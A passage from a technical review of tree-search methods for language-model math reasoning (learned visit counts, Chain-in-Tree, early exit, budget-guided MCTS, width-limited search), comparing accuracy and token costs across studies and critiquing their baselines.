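A small network replaces the visit count with an estimate based on the model's internal state. Each time a state appears during training, the program pairs it with a new list of random coin flips, written as +1 and −1, and trains the network to predict them. If a state has appeared once, the best prediction is the list itself, whose average square is 1. If it has appeared 100 times, the best prediction is the average of its 100 lists, whose average square is about 0.01, so a small output means the state is familiar. Similar states get similar outputs, so visits to one state also add much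 of their count to the estimates for states like it.

The experiments with the new method, LPC-MCTS, covered five recent contests, including three years of AIME, and used models that could write and run code. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over 16 finished solutions per problem, and all the figures come from models trained with the method.

| Model | Direct sampling | Standard MCTS | Learned counts | Tokens per AIME problem, standard | Tokens per AIME problem, learned |
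|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.3% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 730,000 | 430,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 63.8% | 66.5% | 1,350,000 | 1,050,000 |

Compared with standard MCTS, changing the count raised accuracy by 3.8 and 2.7 points and cut tokens by 42% and 22%. Running time hardly changed.

The explanation for the gain is less certain. Zhang and colleagues froze the small network at test time, so a step's "count" no longer changes when the search visits it. During a search, the method gives a fixed preference to steps that were unusual in training, much as PUCT gives a fixed preference to steps to which the model assigns high probability. Visits to one step can't lower another step's bonus within the same search. Even when they updated the network on one branch, 16 updates raised the counts of siblings with the same idea by only 5.5%.

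The comparison with direct sampling is also uneven. A tree for Qwen3-4B used over a million tokens per AIME problem, enough for at least 58 direct traces even if each reached the 18,000-token limit used in training. The natural comparison would be a vote over those traces, because the search in effect takes a vote when it uses agreement among answers to steer towards the majority, and the direct sampling baseline has no such step.

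### Branching less and stopping sooner

If a tree search generates the soda problem's obvious first step, 3 × 12 = 36, four times, three of the copies are redundant. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) adds a check before each expansion. A model rates from 1 to 4 how unavoidable the proposed next step is. If the rating is high, the search continues from that step alone; otherwise it branches. Another version samples several next steps and branches unless more than half of them agree.

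Li tested the rating check on an existing MCTS method, using Qwen3-32B as the generator and judge on 100 MATH500 problems with numerical answers. One chain of thought scored 79% with 781 tokens per problem, MCTS scored 87% with 4,910, and MCTS with the rating check scored 88% with 864. On a set of 316 problems, adding the check to MCTS cut total running time, including the judge's, from 49.4 to 9.2 hours, while accuracy rose from 86% to 88%.

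The program got nine more correct answers per hundred for about 11% more tokens, with almost no tree search. It called the generator about 2.4 times per problem, so most solutions were a short chain with little or no branching. On GSM8K the tree with the check used 170 tokens per problem and a single chain of thought used 462, which is possible only because the tree's prompt produces shorter solutions. The difference from a single chain may therefore come largely from the prompt. The experiment does show that most of the branching in the original search was unnecessary for this model.

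The check also needs a good judge. MCTS scored 80% on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B as the generator. Adding the rating check lowered the score to 68% when Llama was its own judge, the same as a single chain of thought, and to 76% when Qwen3-32B was the judge. A judge that shares the generator's misreading of "half the party" will rate the wrong step as unavoidable, and the program will never write the alternative. Li compared the method with the unmodified search and with single chains, but not with a vote. The unmodified search used as many tokens as six chains on MATH500, so testing a vote among six chains would have taken little compute.

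Kim and colleagues instead save computation by stopping whole searches. *Positive* early exit, an idea from earlier work, stops a search as soon as it finds a solution with a high enough score. They add *negative* early exit, which stops a search that can no longer succeed. They score a solution by multiplying the ratings of its steps, and no rating is above 1, so adding steps can never raise the score. Once every branch that the program could still extend is below the acceptance threshold, no later solution can reach it. This strict condition stopped only about 5% of searches on MATH500, so they loosened it by ignoring branches whose first step had a low rating.

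They also run several rollouts of one search at the same time. Rollouts launched together would all use the same averages and go to the same branch, so their program counts unfinished rollouts as visits. If it launched three at once in the UCT example, two would go to B and the third to A.

| Method | MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B | AMC 2023, Llama-3.1-8B | AMC 2023, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
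| Beam search, width 8 | 72.9% | 87.1% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| MCTS | 75.3% | 88.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| MCTS, early exits and parallel rollouts | 74.8% | 87.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% |

Kim and colleagues found that MCTS with 12 rollouts generated fewer tokens than beam search with a width of 8, at slightly higher accuracy, and that positive early exit widened the difference. They had chosen the beam width so that the two methods would be about equally accurate, which makes this a fair comparison of how many tokens each needs. The result doesn't extend to best-of-N or voting, which they did not run.

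The main benefit was speed under load. Positive early exit cut the time by which 99% of requests had finished by a factor of 1.38 compared with plain MCTS. Adding negative early exit raised the factor to 1.49. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so the accuracy differences on it are within noise.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Many of these findings are compatible because they compare MCTS with different methods. ReSCALE, learned counts and Chain-in-Tree mainly show that one tree search is better than another, while Cinquin and colleagues compare tree search with plain sampling. A search can improve greatly on ordinary MCTS and still get fewer correct answers per token than independent traces. Only two of the experiments compare tree search with plain sampling on mathematics when the tree search uses a similar number of tokens or fewer. ReSCALE's small trees beat plain sampling on GSM8K.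 In Miyamoto and colleagues' tests, ordinary MCTS did worse than plain sampling on MATH500 and slightly better on AIME.

Whether MCTS uses fewer tokens than beam search depends on the budgets and settings, which explains why the two studies disagree. MCTS used fewer tokens than beam search in Kim and colleagues' experiments and more than four times as many in Cinquin and colleagues'. Cinquin and colleagues' beam search generated 24 candidates per step. In Kim and colleagues' version, the number of candidates grows with the square of the beam width, so a width of 8 would mean roughly 64 per step, while their MCTS stopped after 12 rollouts.

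The ranking of methods also depends on the search budget, so a comparison at a single budget could favour either side. In Miyamoto and colleagues' tests on MATH500, ordinary MCTS closed most of its gap to repeated sampling as the budget tripled. In the ReSCALE experiments, the AlphaZero-style search lost three points when its budget more than doubled.

Rollouts determine which scores the search relies on. Cinquin and colleagues' MCTS used ratings of finished solutions, the most reliable kind, but needed 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8. Searches without rollouts use far fewer tokens per round but depend on ratings of partial work. That can succeed when the scorer is well suited to the material. Ugadiarov and colleagues trained their value network on up to 51 solutions per training problem, using the same benchmark and generator that they then tested. Cinquin and colleagues used a general-purpose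 PRM on 23 sets, 21 of which were not part of its training. In the programming tasks where AB-MCTS did well, the score came from running the code.

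## Why gains level off when the search stays shallow

A tree search improves a solution only at the steps where it compares alternatives. If it spends its tokens on dozens of opening steps and gets little further, the model writes the rest of the solution as it would without search, and a larger budget mostly adds more opening steps. A search stays shallow when the program caps its depth or when the token budget runs out before the tree gets deep.

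### Depth caps and exhausted budgets

A depth cap is the largest number of steps that a branch may have. If the cap is 8 and the model needs 12 steps for a problem, the search can't solve it at any budget. Accuracy then levels off at or below the share of problems whose solutions fit under the cap. Raising the cap or making each step longer raises this limit. *DeepSearch* (2025), a training method that uses tree search, sets its cap at about 64 steps of 256 tokens because nearly all solutions to its training problems fit in 16,384 tokens. Caps in steps can't be compared without the step length, since 16 steps hold 8,192 tokens at 512 tokens a step but only 800 if each step is a 50-token line.

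A budget can run out early even without a cap. Suppose a solution takes 12 steps of 200 tokens each, or 2,400 tokens per trace, and the program writes three continuations of every partial solution.

| Depth of the full tree | Steps written | Tokens | Complete traces for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 24,000 | 10 |
| 6 | 1,092 | 218,400 | 91 |
| 8 | 9,840 | 1,968,000 | 820 |
| 12 | 797,160 | about 159 million | about 66,000 |

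Each new level costs about twice as much as all the levels above it together. Practical searches never write the whole tree, so the table mainly gives a sense of how selective they have to be. For beam search with width B and branching factor k, Li counts the steps needed to reach depth D as

steps = sum of k × min(B, kᵗ) for t = 0 to D − 1

With k = 3 and B = 3, beam search generates 3 + 11 × 9 = 102 steps, or 20,400 tokens, to reach the end of a 12-step solution. That is fewer tokens than a full tree needs to reach depth 4.

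Accuracy depends heavily on how the search allocates its tokens. Suppose each step has an independent 90% chance of being right and the scorer never makes a mistake.

| Plan | Tokens | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 2,400 | 28% |
| Full tree to depth 4, best branch finished in one pass | 25,600 | 43% |
| Ten complete traces, best one returned | 24,000 | 96% |
| Three candidates at each of the 12 steps, best one kept | 7,200 | 99% |

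The shallow tree makes the first four steps almost certain to be correct but does not improve the other eight. More openings cannot raise the 43% chance of getting those eight right, although finishing several branches would, at 1,600 tokens each. The result in the last row depends heavily on the scorer being perfect. If the program kept a correct step only 95% of the time, the chance of a correct answer would fall to 54%.

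A tree search that generates three continuations at every level also uses at least 7,200 tokens before it completes its first solution, even if it never switches to another branch.

### Searches that end without an answer

*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a search reaches any final answer, right or wrong. It tests two methods on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. DPTS is a form of MCTS with four branches per node and a depth cap of 16, and SSDP merges similar branches.

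| Benchmark and model | Method | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 3B | DPTS | 29.4% | 52.2% | 66.2% | 71.2% |
| MATH500, 3B | SSDP | 68.8% | 79.4% | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| MATH500, 8B | DPTS | 26.0% | 46.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| MATH500, 8B | SSDP | 67.4% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, 3B | DPTS | 50.0% | 62.9% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| GSM8K, 3B | SSDP | 42.7% | 42.4% | 43.4% | 41.7% |
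| GSM8K, 8B | DPTS | 67.4% | 92.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| GSM8K, 8B | SSDP | 94.2% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.6% |

A search that reaches no answer can't be right, so DPTS with the 8-billion-parameter model can have solved at most 26% of MATH500 at the 3,000-token setting. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single trace from the same model solved 46.0% and used about 800 tokens on average. DPTS used about 4,000 tokens on average at the 3,000-token setting because the program checks the total only after each batch of new steps.

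Mahila and colleagues call this a cold start and attribute it to noisy value estimates, which become informative only after enough rollouts. The number of tokens needed to reach a first answer may also explain much of it. With four branches per node and solutions of about 800 tokens, the first complete solution takes about 3,200 tokens even if the search follows a single path without backtracking. GSM8K solutions are shorter, and DPTS reached answers on far more GSM8K problems with the same budget.

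For the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH500, DPTS's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5% as the budget grew from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. Among the problems it answered, about 80% were correct at the small budget and 64% at the large one. The extra tokens raised accuracy because DPTS answered more problems, and the problems that took longer to finish were harder.

SSDP has the opposite problem. It turns each new step into a vector and merges two sibling steps when their similarity exceeds 0.75, permanently discarding the unexplored branches of one of them. It reaches a first answer quickly but may then have no branches left to extend. It used about 2,000 tokens per problem on average whether its budget was 3,000 or 10,000. With the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 1,308 of 1,319 searches ended because they ran out of branches, and accuracy was about 24%, below that of DPTS.

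Mahila and colleagues suggest that smaller models produce vectors that lie closer together, so the same threshold merges steps that really differ. They did not measure this, and it doesn't explain why the same small model reached an answer far more often on MATH500, which is harder than GSM8K. Perhaps the short arithmetic steps in GSM8K resemble one another more. Whatever the cause, a larger budget can't help once the search has no branches left.

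Other methods also run out of tokens before they finish. Miyamoto and colleagues gave adaptive branching MCTS, with one step per node, 10,000 tokens for each of 60 AIME problems. It completed fewer than one answer on average across the whole set, while repeated sampling completed 365. On MATH500, their beam search kept five partial solutions and wrote ten continuations of each, or 50 candidates per level. Qwen2.5-7B's traces on those problems averaged about 600 tokens, so the beam needed roughly 30,000 tokens to reach the end of a typical solution. Its accuracy was 32.8% at 10,000 tokens, 53.7% at 20,000 and 59.7% at 30,000, and much of this gain probably comes from searches that had enough tokens to finish.

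### Spending the last tokens on finishing

Ordinary MCTS applies the same selection rule to its first token and its last. Late in the run it may open a branch near the root that it can't afford to complete. Budget-Guided MCTS, by Miyamoto and colleagues, makes the rule depend on the share of the budget that remains:

ρ = 1 − (tokens used so far) / (token budget)

ρ falls from 1 to 0 during the search. At each partial solution the program picks the child with the highest value of

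(average corrected rating in the child's branch) + ρ × c × P × √(ln M / m)

where M and m are the numbers of nodes in the parent's branch and the child's, c is a constant and P is a preference computed from the children's ratings. Apart from ρ, the second term is a bonus for little-explored branches like the one in PUCT. Multiplying it by ρ makes the bonus fade as the tokens run out.

The corrected rating favours depth late in the search:

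corrected rating = rating + κ × (1 − ρ) × (depth of the node) / (typical depth of a finished answer)

where κ is a constant. The program estimates the typical depth from the answers it has found so far, and nodes that already contain an answer get no correction.

Suppose a node at depth 1 has two children, with c = √2 and κ = 1, and answers typically come at depth 8. Child A is a single unexplored step rated 0.8. Child B starts a chain of five steps, at depths 2 to 6, all rated 0.7.

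| Budget left | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | **1.84** | 1.12 |
| 50% | **1.44** | 1.16 |
| 10% | 1.13 | **1.19** |

The program explores A while most of the budget is left. When a tenth is left, it extends B, which has a lower rating but is closer to an answer.

The program can also write a new child at any partial solution. It does so when μ + λρσ² exceeds the value of every existing child, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the existing children's ratings and λ is a constant. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so the variance is at most 0.25, and λρσ² adds little at λ = 1. The program therefore adds a new child mainly when the steps that followed the existing children turned out worse than the children themselves.

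The table compares this method with repeated sampling (best-of-N). The MATH500 results cover only the 134 problems at the hardest level, the AIME results cover 60 problems, and all figures are averages over three trials.

| Model and benchmark | Sampling, 10,000 tokens | Guided | Sampling, 20,000 | Guided | Sampling, 30,000 | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 39.3% | 39.3% | 43.8% | 46.5% | 45.0% | 44.3% |
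| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 63.2% | 66.2% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH500 | 76.6% | 78.4% | 76.1% | 80.1% | 76.6% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 3.9% | 7.2% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 15.6% | 15.6% | 16.1% | 18.9% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 25.0% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 30.6% | 35.0% |

On MATH500, the method's average lead over sampling was 0.7 points for Llama (one problem) and 2.5 and 3.3 points for the Qwen models (three to four problems). Its lead over ordinary MCTS was 4.0 to 4.6 points. The method fixes much of what was wrong with MCTS, but sampling was already nearly as accurate.

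The rule for selecting among sampled traces may also have been weak. The scorer's ratings were close to either 0 or 1, so many traces must have been almost tied for the highest score. With Llama on MATH500, 10,000 tokens were enough for about 11 traces per problem and 30,000 for about 33. A vote among that many traces could have broken the ties. Miyamoto and colleagues did not test a vote on MATH500 or AIME, though they used one in a separate experiment on physics problems.

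The guided search reportedly finishes more correct answers than sampling. With Llama on AIME at 10,000 tokens, an average of 103 of its 199 completed answers were correct, compared with 14 of 365 for sampling. However, it returned a correct answer on only about four of the 60 problems, so most of those 103 are probably repeats of the same few solutions. The program produces repeats because it can continue past an answer with a prompt to think again. The repeats are useful to someone who wants many correct traces as training data, but they add little to accuracy.

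An ablation on MATH500 with Llama and Qwen2.5-7B covered all eight combinations of the fading exploration bonus, the reward for depth and the rule for new children, each switched on or off. Averaged over the three budgets and the settings of the other two parts, the fading bonus added 4.5 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. The reward for depth added 0.7 and 1.4 points, and the rule for new children added 0.4 and 0.2. So most of the gain over MCTS came from exploring less as the budget ran down. The effect of the reward for depth was too small to separate from noise in two runs on 134 problems.

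### A cap on the number of branches at each depth

Width-Limited Tree Search, by Xu and colleagues, keeps at most W partial solutions at each depth and can return to some of the earlier ones. Beam search also limits the width, but it drops everything from earlier depths.

Each round extends one partial solution by one step. A scorer rates the new step, and the program updates the average rating of every partial solution that led to it. The program then picks the partial solution with the highest average to extend next, preferring deeper ones in a tie. It can pick only from the deepest level that already holds W partial solutions and from any deeper levels.

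Suppose W = 3 and the program has three partial solutions at depth 1, two at depth 2 and one at depth 3, which has just received a bad rating. The deepest full level is depth 1, so the program can go back to any of the three openings and continue it differently. Once it does, depth 2 also has three partial solutions, and the program can no longer extend the openings. The program can therefore backtrack only as far as the deepest full level, which moves down as levels fill. If all three partial solutions at depth 2 share a mistake, the program can't undo it, just as in beam search.

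The cap also limits the size of the tree. If the search stops after N finished solutions and no solution has more than D steps, the number of steps it writes is at most

W × D + N

With W = 8, N = 16 and the 12-step solutions of the earlier example, the bound is 112 steps, or 22,400 tokens, slightly less than the full three-way tree to depth 4. The bound grows linearly with depth, while the full tree grows exponentially.

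The complete method adds two rules. The first, prefix deletion, removes the partial solutions that share an opening with each finished solution, which makes room for different openings. This raises the upper bound to (N + 1) × W × D + N steps, or 1,648 in the example, although the search actually used far fewer. The second rule stops the search as soon as two finished solutions agree on an answer, and returns the higher-rated of the two.

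Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the ZebraLogic logic puzzles and a set of programming problems. The average and token columns cover all four.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 38.8% | 36,400 | 40.7% | 32.0% | 50.6% |
| Beam search | 40.7% | 47,900 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 55.1% |
| MCTS | 41.2% | 115,400 | 42.0% | 33.3% | 54.4% |
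| Width-limited search | 45.7% | 29,700 | 46.0% | 35.3% | 63.6% |

Width-limited search was the most accurate method and used about a quarter of MCTS's tokens. Half of its average lead over MCTS comes from the logic puzzles. On the two AIME contests combined, it led MCTS by 3.0 points (about two problems in 60) and best-of-16 by 4.3 points (two to three problems). Each contest was run ten times, so sampling noise is smaller here than in most AIME comparisons.

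The token column leaves out the scorer's tokens, which is a large omission. In this experiment Qwen3-14B was both generator and scorer, with its long reasoning mode on only for scoring. On AIME the width-limited search wrote about 65 steps of up to 512 tokens per problem, and the scorer had to reason about each one, whereas best-of-16 has only 16 finished solutions to check. If the scorer writes as much as the generator does for each step, the search's total doubles. A reasoning model may be better used for writing the solutions. In the DeepConf experiments, the smaller Qwen3-8B with reasoning on reached 82.5% on AIME 2025, though with a vote over 512 long traces.

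A separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) to score each step. On MATH500, width-limited search scored 72.4% with 17,000 tokens, beam search 70.2% with 9,900, MCTS 66.4% with 68,900 and best-of-16 66.2% with 12,700. Beam search achieved most of width-limited search's gain over best-of-16 with little more than half the tokens. Averaged over the experiment's four benchmarks, width-limited search took seven times as long as best-of-16, because each step must wait for the previous one.

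### Testing the explanation

Xu and colleagues argue that MCTS levels off because it spends its budget near the root. In their data, MCTS averaged 38.7% accuracy at 33,000 tokens, 41.0% at 65,000 and 41.2% at 115,000. Best-of-N gained only half a point between 17,000 and 36,000 tokens, but shallow search can't explain this because Best-of-N samples complete traces, which always reach full depth. Its plateau has the causes already described for repeated sampling and answer selection.

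The depth data support part of the argument. On large ZebraLogic puzzles, the deepest step the scorer checked averaged 4.7 for MCTS and 10.4 for width-limited search. On small puzzles, all the methods stopped at about step 2 because the solutions are short. Q*, another tree search that limits how many children it adds, also went deeper than MCTS on the large puzzles, reaching step 7.6, but its accuracy over the whole set of puzzles was lower, at 51.4% compared with 54.4%.

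The comparison at similar token counts, still with Qwen3-14B on the same four benchmarks, separates the width cap from the two added rules.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 39.4% | 22,100 |
| MCTS | 38.7% | 32,900 |
| Beam search, width 4, 2 continuations | 41.3% | 20,800 |
| Width cap and backtracking only | 41.7% | 20,900 |
| The same, stopping when two answers agree | 42.2% | 13,600 |
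| The same, with prefix deletion but no early stop | 44.9% | 43,000 |
| Complete method | 45.7% | 29,700 |

With only the width cap and backtracking, the method beats MCTS by 3.0 points and uses a third fewer tokens, which fits the claim that spreading tokens over the whole depth helps. But it beats beam search by only 0.4 points, a lead that comes from the programming problems. On the two AIME contests, beam search is about half a point ahead. Beam search already spreads its tokens evenly over depth, so backtracking adds almost nothing in mathematics.

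Prefix deletion added 3.2 points by making the search try different openings. Stopping on agreement also changes which answer the program returns, since two matching answers now beat a single high-scoring one. With prefix deletion on, this rule raised accuracy on ZebraLogic from 57.5% to 63.6%. The other methods in the comparison had no such rule, and a vote might have improved them too. About a tenth of the complete method's 4.4-point lead over beam search comes from the core design, and the rest from varied openings and the agreement rule.

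As further evidence, Xu and colleagues report that the search backtracked at least once in 59 of 60 solved cases on AIME 2024 and in all 51 on AIME 2025. They don't report how often it backtracked in failed cases, but it probably did so in most of them too, since it did in almost every success. In 10 AIME 2024 cases and 9 AIME 2025 cases, the search reached a wrong answer first and a correct one later. Best-of-N can do the same when its first trace is wrong and a later one is right.

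The scorer also becomes more reliable near the answer, as Cinquin and colleagues found, so a shallow search relies on its least reliable ratings. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the choice of scorer mattered far more than the choice of search method. Replacing the PRM for Llama-3.1-8B with Llama's own judgements reduced the accuracy of width-limited search from 62.4% to 45.1%, averaged over four benchmarks, and its lead over beam search from 5.5 points to 2.7.

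MCTS also differed in its use of forced completion. When it had too few finished solutions at the end of its expansion budget, the program completed selected partial solutions in a single pass, with no scorer checking the steps. MCTS's low accuracy therefore reflects both a shallow tree and an unsupervised ending. Giving every method the same completion rule, or letting MCTS continue until its branches ended naturally, would help separate these two effects. Step length also matters. Cutting it from 512 to 128 tokens raised the accuracy of width-limited search from 40.7% to 43.3% on the two AIME contests, but used 2.2 times as many tokens.

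The branches near the root may also be nearly identical, which would waste tokens at any depth. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sampled continuations from the same partial solution during a beam search on GSM8K. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means their vectors point in the same direction. If only 1.5 of every three branches are different, the 81 partial solutions at depth 4 of the earlier tree contain about five distinct ones.

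One remedy is to compare the sibling steps at each point. If they are unusually similar, the program keeps only the best two and writes two continuations of each instead of four. With Qwen3-32B on MATH500, this cut MCTS guided by the model's own confidence from 134,000 tokens per problem to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. When a PRM scored the steps instead, tokens fell less, from 27,800 to 18,100, and accuracy stayed at 84%. On AIME 2024, the confidence-guided search used 31% fewer tokens but lost 3.3 points, or one problem. The MATH500 result suggests that much of the original tree was redundant, though even the reduced tree used more tokens than an ordinary beam search, which scored 86.7% with 10,000.

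Allowing a tree to grow deeper is not enough to improve accuracy either. Ugadiarov and colleagues raised the width, maximum depth and number of rounds of their AlphaZero-style search together, and it lost accuracy on GSM8K. ReSCALE held its accuracy with the same increases, so the loss came from how the older search divided its visits.

In theory, searching over steps should scale better with solution length than sampling whole solutions. If each of 12 steps is right half the time, one trace in 4,096 is entirely right, while a search that can recognise a correct step needs only a few samples at each step. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove a version of this for beam search that ranks partial solutions by the model's own probabilities. The main search-related term in their guarantee grows polynomially with solution length,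 while the corresponding terms for best-of-N can grow exponentially.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that, at every length, the opening of the best solution is more probable under the model than any other opening of that length, by a fixed margin. The best solution's next token is then always the model's most probable one, so greedy decoding would find that solution with a single trace. The theorem still matters for a program that can only sample from a model and has to estimate its probabilities. But it doesn't cover the problems for which people use search, where the model's most probable solution is wrong and a scorer has to find a better one.
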